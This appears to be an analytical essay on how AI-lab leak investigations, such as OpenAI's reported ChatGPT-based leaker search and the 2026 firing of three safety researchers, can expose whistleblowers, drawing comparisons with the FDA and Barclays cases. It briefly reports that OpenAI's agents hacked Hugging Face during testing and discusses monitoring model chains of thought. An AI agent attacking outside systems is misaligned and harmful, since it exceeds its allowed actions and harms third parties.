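### OpenAI's custom ChatGPT

OpenAI has reportedly automated the early steps of leak investigations. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team feeds articles about the company's internal affairs into a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the tool identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

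The report relies on one unnamed person, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal agent with access to Slack messages and Google Docs, which could be used for this purpose. The engineers had designed the agent to help employees analyse data, so its existence makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

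If the report is right, the main effect is probably that investigations take less work. A keyword search often fails when a journalist paraphrases, so somebody would have to read through a lot of messages. A language model can quickly match passages by meaning. A lab that used to investigate only its worst leaks could then investigate the leak behind any article it disliked, including one about a shortened safety test.

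The same tool would presumably work on the text of an anonymous hotline report. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI has used it this way, though the company's published policy no longer forbids it.

### One source among two thousand people

As The Decoder describes it, OpenAI's tool only suggests possible sources. Suppose a lab relied more heavily on software and had it flag employees whose activity resembles a leaker's. Say it flags the true source 80% of the time and each innocent person only 2% of the time. These numbers are invented, and fairly generous to the software. If 2,000 people had access to the leaked document and one of them is the source, the software will flag about 40 innocent people on average (1,999 × 0.02). The chance that a flagged person is the source is

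0.8 / (0.8 + 40) ≈ 2%.

Only about one in 50 people the software flags is a leaker, but a manager who hears that it catches 80% of leakers may well assume that a flagged person is probably guilty.

Further evidence can greatly raise the probability that a flagged employee is the source, when that evidence is rare among innocent people. If 60 people, including the source, opened the draft that contained the newspaper's mistake about the training run, the software would flag about 1.2 innocent readers, so a flagged reader would be the source about 40% of the time. If half of all sources leave some trace of contact with the journalist on company systems, and only 1% of other employees do, a flagged reader with such a trace would be the source about 97% of the time.

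Contact with an outside safety researcher is much weaker evidence. A source who leaked through such a researcher might again leave a trace half the time. But if the draft's readers work on safety, perhaps 30% of the innocent ones also talk to outside researchers as part of their jobs. Finding this contact therefore raises the probability that the suspect is the source only from 40% to 53%.

| What a person matches (all rates invented) | Expected innocent matches | Chance that a match is the source |
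|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among 2,000 with access | 40 | 2% |
| Flagged and opened the early draft | 1.2 | 40% |
| Flagged, opened the draft and talked to outside safety researchers | 0.35 | 53% |
| Flagged, opened the draft and contacted the journalist | 0.01 | 97% |

Some messaging apps can delete messages automatically after a set time, and investigators may find this setting suspicious. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent staff used it, finding it on a flagged reader's phone would raise the probability that the reader was the leaker from 40% to about 50%.

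These calculations treat each piece of evidence as independent. If the software already counts contact with outsiders, an investigator who adds the same contact counts it twice. The calculations also assume that the source is on the list, rather than someone else, such as an investor or a former employee.

### The article about Astra

The best-documented leak inquiry at an AI lab concerned the design of Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety researchers read these steps for signs of misbehavior. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to read these steps. Jasmine Wang and leaders from several labs, including OpenAI, were co-authors.

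By summer 2026 all three worked at OpenAI, where Korbak and Balesni dealt with outsiders as part of their work. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR staff study the incident in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR had contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to help with the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

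The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that let models reason at length without writing the steps down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

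On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating the leak.

OpenAI's global security investigations team, which also takes reports of misconduct, then called in Wang, Korbak, Balesni and others. The investigators asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators told them that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' conversations with him on Signal. They saw that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages for those chats. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press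 Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

### The reasons OpenAI gave the three

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post in full. He says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He told the Journal that the company had objected to his use of unsanctioned channels.

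Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ reported that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang was given a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, quoted in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but nobody did, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own in her phone's mail app. She told the Journal she had asked nearly a year earlier. She says that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately, asked IT again to remove the access, and told nobody else what the email contained.

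All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, they also denied being the source for The Information's article, Engadget reported. Greenblatt says he wasn't the source of any confidential information in the article either.

### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It also told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data handled its research (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). OpenAI didn't say what the information was.

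In a longer statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the three described in their letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves it unclear what it did object to.

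OpenAI has a reasonable case. The Journal described its model designs as among its most closely guarded secrets. An honest employee who decides which details are safe to share can still give away something important, and if his messages delete automatically, the company can't check his judgement. OpenAI may also have good reasons for keeping its evidence private, such as the employees' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit, or the difficulty of describing a secret without revealing it.

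The three had also criticised OpenAI publicly and kept their jobs for a while, which supports the company's explanation. The blogger thezvi, who is sceptical of that explanation, quotes Korbak in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* as writing that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI more than 10% likely to kill all humans. If OpenAI wanted to silence them, it could have acted sooner, although it may have been waiting for an excuse.

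But OpenAI is asking outsiders to believe in a serious breach that it won't describe, and the three say they have never received a written explanation of what they mishandled. The leak inquiry was meant to find out who gave The Information its story. In its statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information but doesn't identify any of them as the source. Mishandling is much easier to establish than leaking, since it can cover using the wrong app. Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If that's true, finding them on his phone was very weak evidence that he had leaked anything.

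OpenAI could clear up part of the dispute by saying whether it had authorised Balesni to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. Details of how the company treated other people caught up in the inquiry would be even more useful. If an engineer with no public views on safety had also used Signal for work with outsiders and kept his job, the three would have a much stronger argument that OpenAI used its rules as a pretext. If he had lost his job too, OpenAI's account would be more believable.

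### After the dismissals

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They called the three people OpenAI had dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. Finally, they asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

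The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but they can't compel answers with a letter of this kind. OpenAI had replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply to this one, and the three don't seem to have sued.

The three had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, and to discussions with the staff responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

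An engineer whom OpenAI assigns to brief Apollo knows he may talk to it, but the agreements are narrow. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors have no Slack access and can talk only to certain people. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so publicly. All three former researchers see these terms as a retreat from Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

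None of this clearly helps an employee who wants to approach an assessor about a problem outside the agreed scope. Balesni's experience suggests that such an employee would be wise to get any permission in writing.

### How a leak inquiry can reach safety critics

Wang, Korbak and Balesni had raised their concerns under their own names, to colleagues and in public, so OpenAI had no anonymous reporter to identify. The case better illustrates how an inquiry can reach safety critics even if nobody sets out to find them. The Information's article was about a design that made a model harder to monitor. The people most likely to know about that design and to discuss such things with outsiders included the safety researchers who had been arguing against it. If investigators searched Slack for messages resembling the article, they would probably have found Balesni's link to Greenblatt's proposal.

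Questioning the three was therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The investigators' later conduct matters more, and the inquiry seems to have moved some way from its original question. They first asked who had told The Information about Astra, then what three employees had written to Greenblatt, and then about the settings on the employees' messaging app. Wang lost her job over an inbox that nobody has publicly connected with the article. Each step may have seemed sensible to the investigators, but people who work with outsiders under informal rules have probably broken a written rule at some point, and a search that extends to their private phones will tend to find the violation.

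Asking employees for their personal phones can also put people who report anonymously at risk. Suppose the researcher who reported the shortened safety test used her own phone to visit the hotline, and the lab later investigates an unrelated leak that involves her project. If she unlocks the phone for investigators looking for chats with a journalist, they may see the hotline's web page in her browser or her messages to a lawyer. If she refuses, they may conclude that she is the leaker. A lab could reduce this risk by having an outside lawyer examine the phone and pass on only what concerns the leak. In the OpenAI case, the company's own security officers examined the phones, according to the Journal.

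### The 2024 dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, following an internal investigation that The Information reported. It wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which worked on how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves. Izmailov had also been on that team before moving to reasoning research.

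The detailed account comes from Aschenbrenner, in a podcast interview that thezvi summarised sympathetically in *OpenAI #8*, warning that it was only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner says HR gave him an official warning for sharing his memo about OpenAI's poor security with the board. Later, a team went through his communications and objected to a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier, from which he says he had removed the confidential parts. The company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) in 2027 or 2028, which he says reflected his own team's publicly stated mission.

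OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of being unforthcoming because he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to. It was a Google Doc, so the company could easily have checked. He says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written the security memo. OpenAI has denied this, telling The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

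Like Balesni, he says he removed the secrets from a document before sharing it with an outsider, and both men believed that OpenAI allowed this. The two cases suggest that OpenAI let sharing redacted documents become customary without making clear who decides whether a document is safe to share. But both cases are disputed and known largely from the people who lost their jobs, so they don't establish how OpenAI usually behaves. Requiring a named person to approve each redacted version would have protected OpenAI's secrets better and given both men an approval to cite.

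If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI was much more open about its reasons in 2024 than in 2026, when it gave Korbak a brief oral explanation. thezvi suggests that the earlier case may have influenced the later one, because being explicit with Aschenbrenner made the company look worse. This is speculation, though a company's lawyers could easily conclude from the first case that it is safer to say less. Giving less detail would also make retaliation harder to prove, since an employee can't easily challenge a reason the company never fully explained to her.

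### Meta and Google

Like OpenAI, Meta has dismissed employees for leaks. It told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. It said its ban on leaks applied regardless of intent, so an employee who leaked out of concern for safety would also have broken it. Meta didn't identify the people or describe what they had leaked. Some may have been whistleblowers, but many leaks from technology companies are about products or office politics, and people dismissed over those rarely publish open letters. Safety researchers are therefore probably overrepresented in the public record of leak dismissals.

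An older case at Google started with a security alert instead of an article. In January 2021, Google locked the account of Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team. The company said its systems had detected that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with external accounts. Axios reported that Mitchell had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had left the company in a bitter dispute in December 2020. Google dismissed Mitchell in February for breaking its code of conduct and security policies.

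Mitchell was already an open critic, so Google didn't reveal her identity either. But the same alert would have identified her if she had been collecting the files for an anonymous complaint.

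## Security teams and whistleblowers in government and banking

No AI lab is publicly known to have searched its logs for the author of a hotline report. Evidence on what security teams do when somebody senior wants a whistleblower's name must therefore come from older institutions, where officials could demand documents and publish what they found. Two cases are unusually well documented. A US government agency monitored the computers of five of its own scientists, and the chief executive of the British bank Barclays tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter.

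### Five scientists at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. In January 2009 a group of its scientists wrote to President-elect Obama's transition team, complaining that managers had corrupted the scientific review of devices. Over the next 15 months several newspaper articles quoted internal FDA documents, some with confidential information from manufacturers. One article, in The New York Times on 28 March 2010, named a scientist who had objected to a scanning device made by General Electric (GE). GE's lawyers asked the FDA to investigate the leak.

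The fullest account of what followed is *Review of the Food and Drug Administration’s Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The inspector general, an independent watchdog within HHS, withheld the scientists' names because whistleblower law may have protected them, and called the man in the article Scientist 1.

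Managers in the FDA's devices centre already suspected Scientist 1. After an earlier leak, in October 2009, they had checked a document system's access log and concluded that only he had opened the relevant files without a valid reason. But this evidence fits a whistleblower about as well as a leaker.

The centre's director saw GE's letter on 21 April 2010 and asked for ways to identify the source. The FDA's chief information officer and its head of information security proposed monitoring Scientist 1's computer, and a contractor installed the software the next day. The inspector general found no sign that anybody had considered another method or consulted a lawyer first. According to the *Joint Staff Report on FDA*, written by congressional staff, someone also asked the chief information officer to search FDA employees' emails for the source of the leak.

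### What the software captured

The FDA used a program called Spector, which took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords. At one screenshot every five seconds, eight hours of laptop use would produce 5,760 screenshots. A second program, EnCase, copied the contents of the laptop and sometimes of personal memory sticks that Scientist 1 had plugged into it.

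Spector could not be set to capture only relevant material, so the contractor's staff went through tens of thousands of pictures by hand, using a single page of search terms. The page listed the word "colonography", the letter K followed by a string of numbers (the label on a type of device application), and six colleagues for whom managers thought Scientist 1 was secretly writing reports. These terms determined which pictures the staff passed on to managers, but did not affect what the software recorded or what the staff saw.

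The pictures showed private webmail as well as work email. In early June the contractor produced an interim report that sorted people by their role in these communications. One category was for journalists, and another was for outsiders, including a member of Congress and congressional staff. Partly because of emails between Scientist 1 and his colleagues, the FDA extended the monitoring to four more scientists, none of whom the Times article had named. The inquiry had begun with one man's leak, but it now recorded in some detail who shared his concerns.

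In January 2012 the scientists also complained that the FDA had gotten into their password-protected Gmail messages to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel and other oversight bodies, according to the National Whistleblower Center, whose director was their lead lawyer. The Office of Special Counsel is the federal agency that protects government whistleblowers. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had looked at the keystroke logs or logged in to the scientists' private accounts. He also found no evidence that the FDA had aimed the software at messages to Congress or the press. The FDA had collected those messages because Spector took screenshots of whatever was on the screen, which would have included any complaint to the Special Counsel.

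Both accounts could be largely true. The FDA probably didn't set out to read its scientists' complaints, but it did read some of them.

### What the inspector general concluded

The inspector general thought the FDA had good reason to worry about leaks. Its staff also saw a notice at every login that they had no right to privacy on its computers. He mainly criticised the agency for not working out beforehand, with a lawyer, whether such intrusive software was appropriate and how to respect whistleblower law. Neither the FDA nor the centre had a policy on monitoring employees, and neither could produce the written instructions that the contractor's team leader had given to the analyst.

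He didn't rule on whether the monitoring was legal, because the courts were considering that. His evidence was also incomplete because the former chief information officer declined an interview and the scientists' lawyer didn't respond. The scientists had previously taken complaints to his office, and the FDA had asked it to investigate the scientists. The office refused in May 2010, when Spector had already been running for nearly four weeks, noting that it had no evidence of a crime and that whistleblower law might cover the disclosures.

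The monitoring found that an employee had emailed out several manufacturers' confidential information, and the centre notified those manufacturers in 2011. However, the emails dated from July or August 2010, months after the Times article. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. Scientist 1 went on administrative leave in July 2010, and his appointment expired that month. Of the other four scientists, two also lost their positions, one received notice of removal but later returned for a time, and one stayed.

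The FDA adopted an interim monitoring policy in September 2013. Senior managers must now take legal advice before authorising monitoring, record the reason, the facts and the scope, and keep the monitoring as narrow as its purpose allows. The inspector general judged that the policy met his recommendations. He was assessing a document less than five months old, so his judgement isn't evidence that managers follow it. Approval by senior managers is also a weak protection when the complaint is about senior managers, as it was at Barclays.

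### The letter to the Barclays board

On 21 June 2016 a member of the Barclays board received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter criticised the hiring of an executive and chief executive Jes Staley's role in dealing with concerns about the man at a previous employer. Three days later a second letter with similar complaints reached the bank's New York office, apparently from a group of employees.

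Staley believed that the first letter was malicious and that its author was outside the bank and so not covered by the whistleblowing policy. On 28 June he asked Group Security, the unit that investigated threats to the bank, to identify the author. He didn't try to identify the author of the second letter because it was presented as coming from staff, even though he thought the same person had probably written both. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) explains that this distinction was flawed because tracing the first author could also identify the second, whom Staley himself thought the policy might protect.

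The next day the heads of compliance, legal and human resources met Staley, along with his chief of staff. He was told that trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter was generally a bad idea and that he shouldn't do it here. The bank's whistleblowing team told Security the same, and Security stopped before taking any specific steps to trace the author. The rules worked the first time because a team outside Security had the standing to refuse, and both Staley and Security accepted the refusal.

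On 8 July Compliance told Staley by telephone that the allegations about recruitment seemed unsubstantiated so far, and that it wouldn't try to identify the author in these circumstances. The British regulators accepted that Staley misunderstood this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. On 11 July he told Security that he had clearance to resume. He didn't tell Compliance, and nothing in the regulators' published accounts suggests that Security checked with it.

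Security had twice asked human resources for the letter but never received it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice from PRA to Mr Staley* recounts that Staley's office then supplied the envelope. A Barclays employee in the United States passed it to outside contacts, who by 27 July had found the date, time, place and cost of the postage. Security then tried to get video of the person buying the postage, and on 3 August told Staley that it had failed.

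The contacts included the US Postal Service's criminal investigators, according to *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019), which describes the findings of New York's banking regulator. Someone at the bank told a postal inspector that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". The letter was about the hiring of an executive, and the bank had no evidence of a crime. The postal inspectors might well have refused the request if the bank had described the letter honestly.

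None of this required the bank's own computer records. Even if a lab fully locked down its telemetry, it could still trace a whistleblower by other means if its chief executive wanted to and its security staff had contacts willing to help.

### What the regulators decided

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Staley £321,200, and its Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £321,230. The total of £642,430 was about 14% of his annual pay as the regulators calculated it, after a 30% discount for settling early. The regulators found that he had failed to act with "due skill, care and diligence", in particular because he was a subject of the complaint and should have kept his distance from it. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus, and he kept his job.

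New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018. According to the law firm Orrick (2018), the department found that the bank had failed to put effective controls around its whistleblowing programme and to report the misconduct immediately after discovering it. Hamblin adds that the bank's most senior managers and board members had been exempt from its annual whistleblowing training.

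New York's account is harder on Staley than the British one. According to Hamblin's summary, the head of the whistleblowing team told Staley directly that the letters were a whistleblowing matter and that none of the narrow exceptions applied. Three days later, Staley resumed the search. If this is right, it is harder to believe that he misunderstood. But nobody in Compliance had written the warnings down, so the regulators had to rely partly on people's memories.

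The British regulators also required Barclays to tell them every year, until the end of 2020, about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England. The directors responsible for the bank's whistleblowing arrangements had to vouch personally for those arrangements. Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018) reported that the New York regulator would oversee the bank's whistleblowing functions too. A duty to report searches makes them harder to start casually, but it relies on the people who write the report knowing about them, and Barclays' compliance staff hadn't known about the search in July 2016.

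### Which safeguards failed

An organisation can limit a search for a person in at least four ways. It can restrict the purpose of the search, require somebody to authorise it, filter what the searchers see, and have somebody else check what they did.

| Safeguard | FDA | Barclays |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Legitimate at first, but no rule stopped the inquiry from spreading | Policy allowed a search only for authors of false and malicious reports |
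| Authorisation | No policy and no legal advice beforehand | Compliance decided in practice, but the chief executive claimed to have clearance |
| Filtering | Software recorded everything and people sorted it later | Security never got the letter, but did get the envelope |
| Oversight | Inspector general reviewed the monitoring after it had ended | Board found out about six months after the search |

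At the FDA, the filtering failure probably did the most damage. Even if a lawyer had reviewed the monitoring, they might have approved it, since the leak was real and the log-on notice was broad, and Spector would still have captured letters to Congress. At Barclays, the problem was authorisation. The bank had a good rule and people willing to enforce it, and a call from Security to Compliance on 11 July would have ended the search. By Hamblin's account, the whistleblowing team had told the head of security not to continue without express approval from Compliance.

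In both cases, managers outside the security team demanded a name. The FDA's security officials suggested the method, but they were answering a request from the centre that the scientists had criticised. Barclays' security staff stopped looking when Compliance objected and started again when the chief executive told them to. On this evidence, security staff tend to do what senior people ask. That is mildly reassuring about the staff, but a rule that binds only them doesn't cover the people most likely to want a whistleblower's name.

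Both searches became public because somebody discovered them, and a quiet search that succeeded might never have come to light.

### What the federal rules forbid

In October 2011, the month the FDA's monitoring ended, President Obama set up the US government's insider-threat programmes through *Executive Order 13587*. The order covers agencies that use classified computer networks, so it wouldn't obviously have governed the FDA scientists' ordinary office laptops. Each agency it covers must run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and must assess its own compliance every year (Federal Register, 2011).

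The order includes one sentence on whistleblowers. Programmes under it "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, as quoted in FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013). The word "detect" makes this stronger than anything in California's SB 53, because the order forbids looking for a protected disclosure as well as punishing one. But the word "seek" limits the ban to deliberate attempts, so it doesn't cover an analyst who comes across a complaint while looking for a spy. Like most executive orders, this one gives employees no right to sue if an agency breaks it.

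In November 2012 the White House added minimum standards for insider-threat programmes. They require an agency to put a senior official in charge, monitor what users do on classified networks, and give the programme's analysts access to records from security, personnel and other departments. Analysts must also be trained in privacy and civil-liberties law. The standards therefore make agencies combine the kinds of records that can identify a whistleblower, and rely largely on training and legal advice to prevent misuse.

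The Office of Special Counsel has addressed monitoring more directly. In June 2012, while the office was investigating the FDA's conduct, Special Counsel Carolyn Lerner issued a memorandum to all federal agencies. *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies* (VanRoekel and Bershteyn, 2012) relayed it from the White House budget office to agencies' chief information officers and general counsels. Lerner urged agencies to ensure that monitoring didn't discourage staff from reporting wrongdoing. She called monitoring designed to target protected disclosures to her office or to inspectors general "highly problematic" (quoted in Nextgov, *OSC sends a stern warning about reading employees’ emails*, 2012). She also warned that deliberate targeting could lead to a finding that the agency had retaliated.

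Her successor, Henry Kerner, updated the memorandum in February 2018, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Issues Guidance to Agencies on Implementing New Whistleblower Protections* (2018). The new version also concerned insider-threat programmes, according to *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns* by the Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group that had pressed for clearer guidance. The new memorandum reminded agencies that nobody may interfere with an employee's right to give information to Congress.

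The memoranda urge agencies to act but don't themselves forbid anything. Their force comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which bans retaliatory "personnel actions" against federal staff. The HHS inspector general interpreted that term to include singling out an employee for computer surveillance. If he is right, a federal employee could challenge such surveillance as retaliation without waiting to be dismissed.

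These rules restrict the purpose of monitoring, so they do little to protect a scientist if an analyst accidentally reads the scientist's letter to Congress. In the FDA case, the inspector general found no evidence that the agency had aimed its software at protected disclosures, so the FDA could probably have argued that it complied with both the order's ban and Lerner's warning.

### Who checks that agencies comply

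Agencies report their yearly self-assessments to a steering committee of senior officials. According to the text published by the White House, the order also provides for independent assessments by an interagency task force and by an "executive agent", a role that the Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency share. These bodies have a lot of expertise in catching insiders, and they seem more likely to notice that a programme monitors too little than that it has read somebody's complaint.

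Inspectors general and the Special Counsel are better placed to notice that, though they often rely on someone to complain first. The Special Counsel's office has acted on small problems, such as Energy Department posters that told staff to report "Possible Insider Threat Indicators" without mentioning their right to blow the whistle. It had the department take the posters down after a letter from the Project On Government Oversight, according to the group's *After Push from POGO, Whistleblower Watchdog Significantly Advances Whistleblower Protections*. That was useful, but an improper search of a log is harder to notice because, unlike a poster, it isn't visible to anyone walking past.

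No public audit seems to show that the ban on detecting protected disclosures works. Such an audit would have to compare a sample of analysts' searches with complaints from staff. This would be delicate because the auditors would need to know who had complained. Without an audit, the lack of known violations is weak evidence of compliance. The rules may well have made agencies more careful, but nobody outside government can say by how much.

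### How an AI lab differs

Much of what happened in both cases could also happen at an AI lab, where executives may be the subject of a report and also have authority over the security team. Meta's keystroke software worked much like Spector, though only in certain apps and websites. A lab can also copy these institutions' better practices, such as the FDA's written authorisations or Barclays' leaving the decision to Compliance.

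A lab can't easily create an equivalent of the inspector general, whose office is part of the department but independent by statute. The FDA gave the office more than six terabytes of documents, emails and screenshots, and the office then published findings that embarrassed the agency. A lab's own auditors work for the lab, which decides what they may read and whether anyone else sees their conclusions.

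Government employers also face legal limits that private companies don't. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches limits what the FDA may do to its staff but doesn't bind a private company. Courts have read the Whistleblower Protection Act to cover disclosures to the press, unless a law specifically prohibits them. An FDA scientist who talks to a newspaper may therefore have protection that a researcher at an AI lab in San Francisco would lack.

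AI labs also have no equivalent of bank supervisors. British regulators could fine Staley personally and require Barclays to report future searches, and New York's could fine the bank $15 million. The fines for breaching SB 53's whistleblower section are far smaller. Supervision also affected how the Barclays board responded when it learned of the search in early 2017. The board commissioned an investigation, and in March the bank notified both British regulators. An AI lab's board that made the same discovery would have no such supervisor to notify, and could decide to deal with the matter privately.

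## Separating security staff from reports by rules and reporting lines

AI labs have no regulator like a bank supervisor, but they can write their own rules about what security staff may learn about people who file reports. A lab can send reports to another unit so that security staff never receive them. It can forbid anyone from asking security staff to identify a report's author. It can also forbid security staff from using or passing on the author's identity if they learn it by accident.

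Keeping reports away from security staff does little without the two bans. Suppose the researcher's report about the shortened safety test goes to Compliance and security never sees it. Her manager hears that somebody has complained and asks a friend in security which employees have recently visited the hotline's website. If the lab has only changed where reports go, neither the manager nor the friend has broken a rule. Similarly, Barclays' security unit tried to trace the author of a letter it never received.

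A whistleblower could be exposed just as easily by accident. An analyst looking for malware might notice that her laptop had contacted the hotline and mention it at lunch, even though he had never received the report and nobody had asked him to identify its author.

A lab can change where reports go with little difficulty. The bans are harder to accept because they restrict executives and require analysts to withhold information from their own managers.

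### Why separation might work

The argument for relying on separation goes roughly like this:

1. Reports go to a unit other than security.
2. That unit can deal with them without security's data.
3. If somebody wants an exception, a person with no stake in the matter decides.
4. If somebody breaks the rules, somebody else notices.
5. So security staff won't identify reporters unless a neutral person has agreed that they should.

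The first premise is enough for many reports. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes its review of safety concerns as a check on whether the right people made a decision with enough information, not a formal investigation. Compliance can often check that by talking to the people who made the decision. The premises are harder to rely on when a report is about security itself, depends on a disputed fact, or ends up in a newspaper.

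### When the report accuses security

Reuters reported in November 2026, in the story carried by NDTV, that employees had complained about OpenAI's security since before ChatGPT's launch. Three people familiar with the company's practices said it hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, which are closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the company didn't always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its tools regularly and has a strong approach under Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer in October 2024.

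A New York Times story, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They warned that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no extra protections afterward. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues.

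These employees wrote under their own names, and neither story mentions an attempt to identify someone who reported anonymously. According to employees who spoke to the Times, Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. An anonymous report that security is weak therefore criticises the people with the most authority over the logs, who would have a motive to identify its author.

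Even well-meaning security staff can be a poor choice to read such a report first. When the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI how it had broken in, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Most people would be irritated to have their work picked apart like this, but Stuckey knew who had done it, and an anonymous reporter would presumably not want him to know that.

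Under OpenAI's policy, who handles this case depends on how the report is classified. The policy lists weaknesses in monitoring as a safety concern, so a report like the two employees' emails would go to Compliance. But it classifies improper system access and bypassed controls as misconduct, which Security may investigate. The company's conflict-of-interest check should keep Security from investigating itself, but the policy doesn't specify who makes the check or who would take over the case.

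One candidate is an internal audit team, which checks a company's risk management and reports directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that the team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. He warns that senior management can capture it and that it adds friction. The team would also need someone who understands sandboxes, probably from outside the company, because most insiders with that knowledge will work for the people being criticized.

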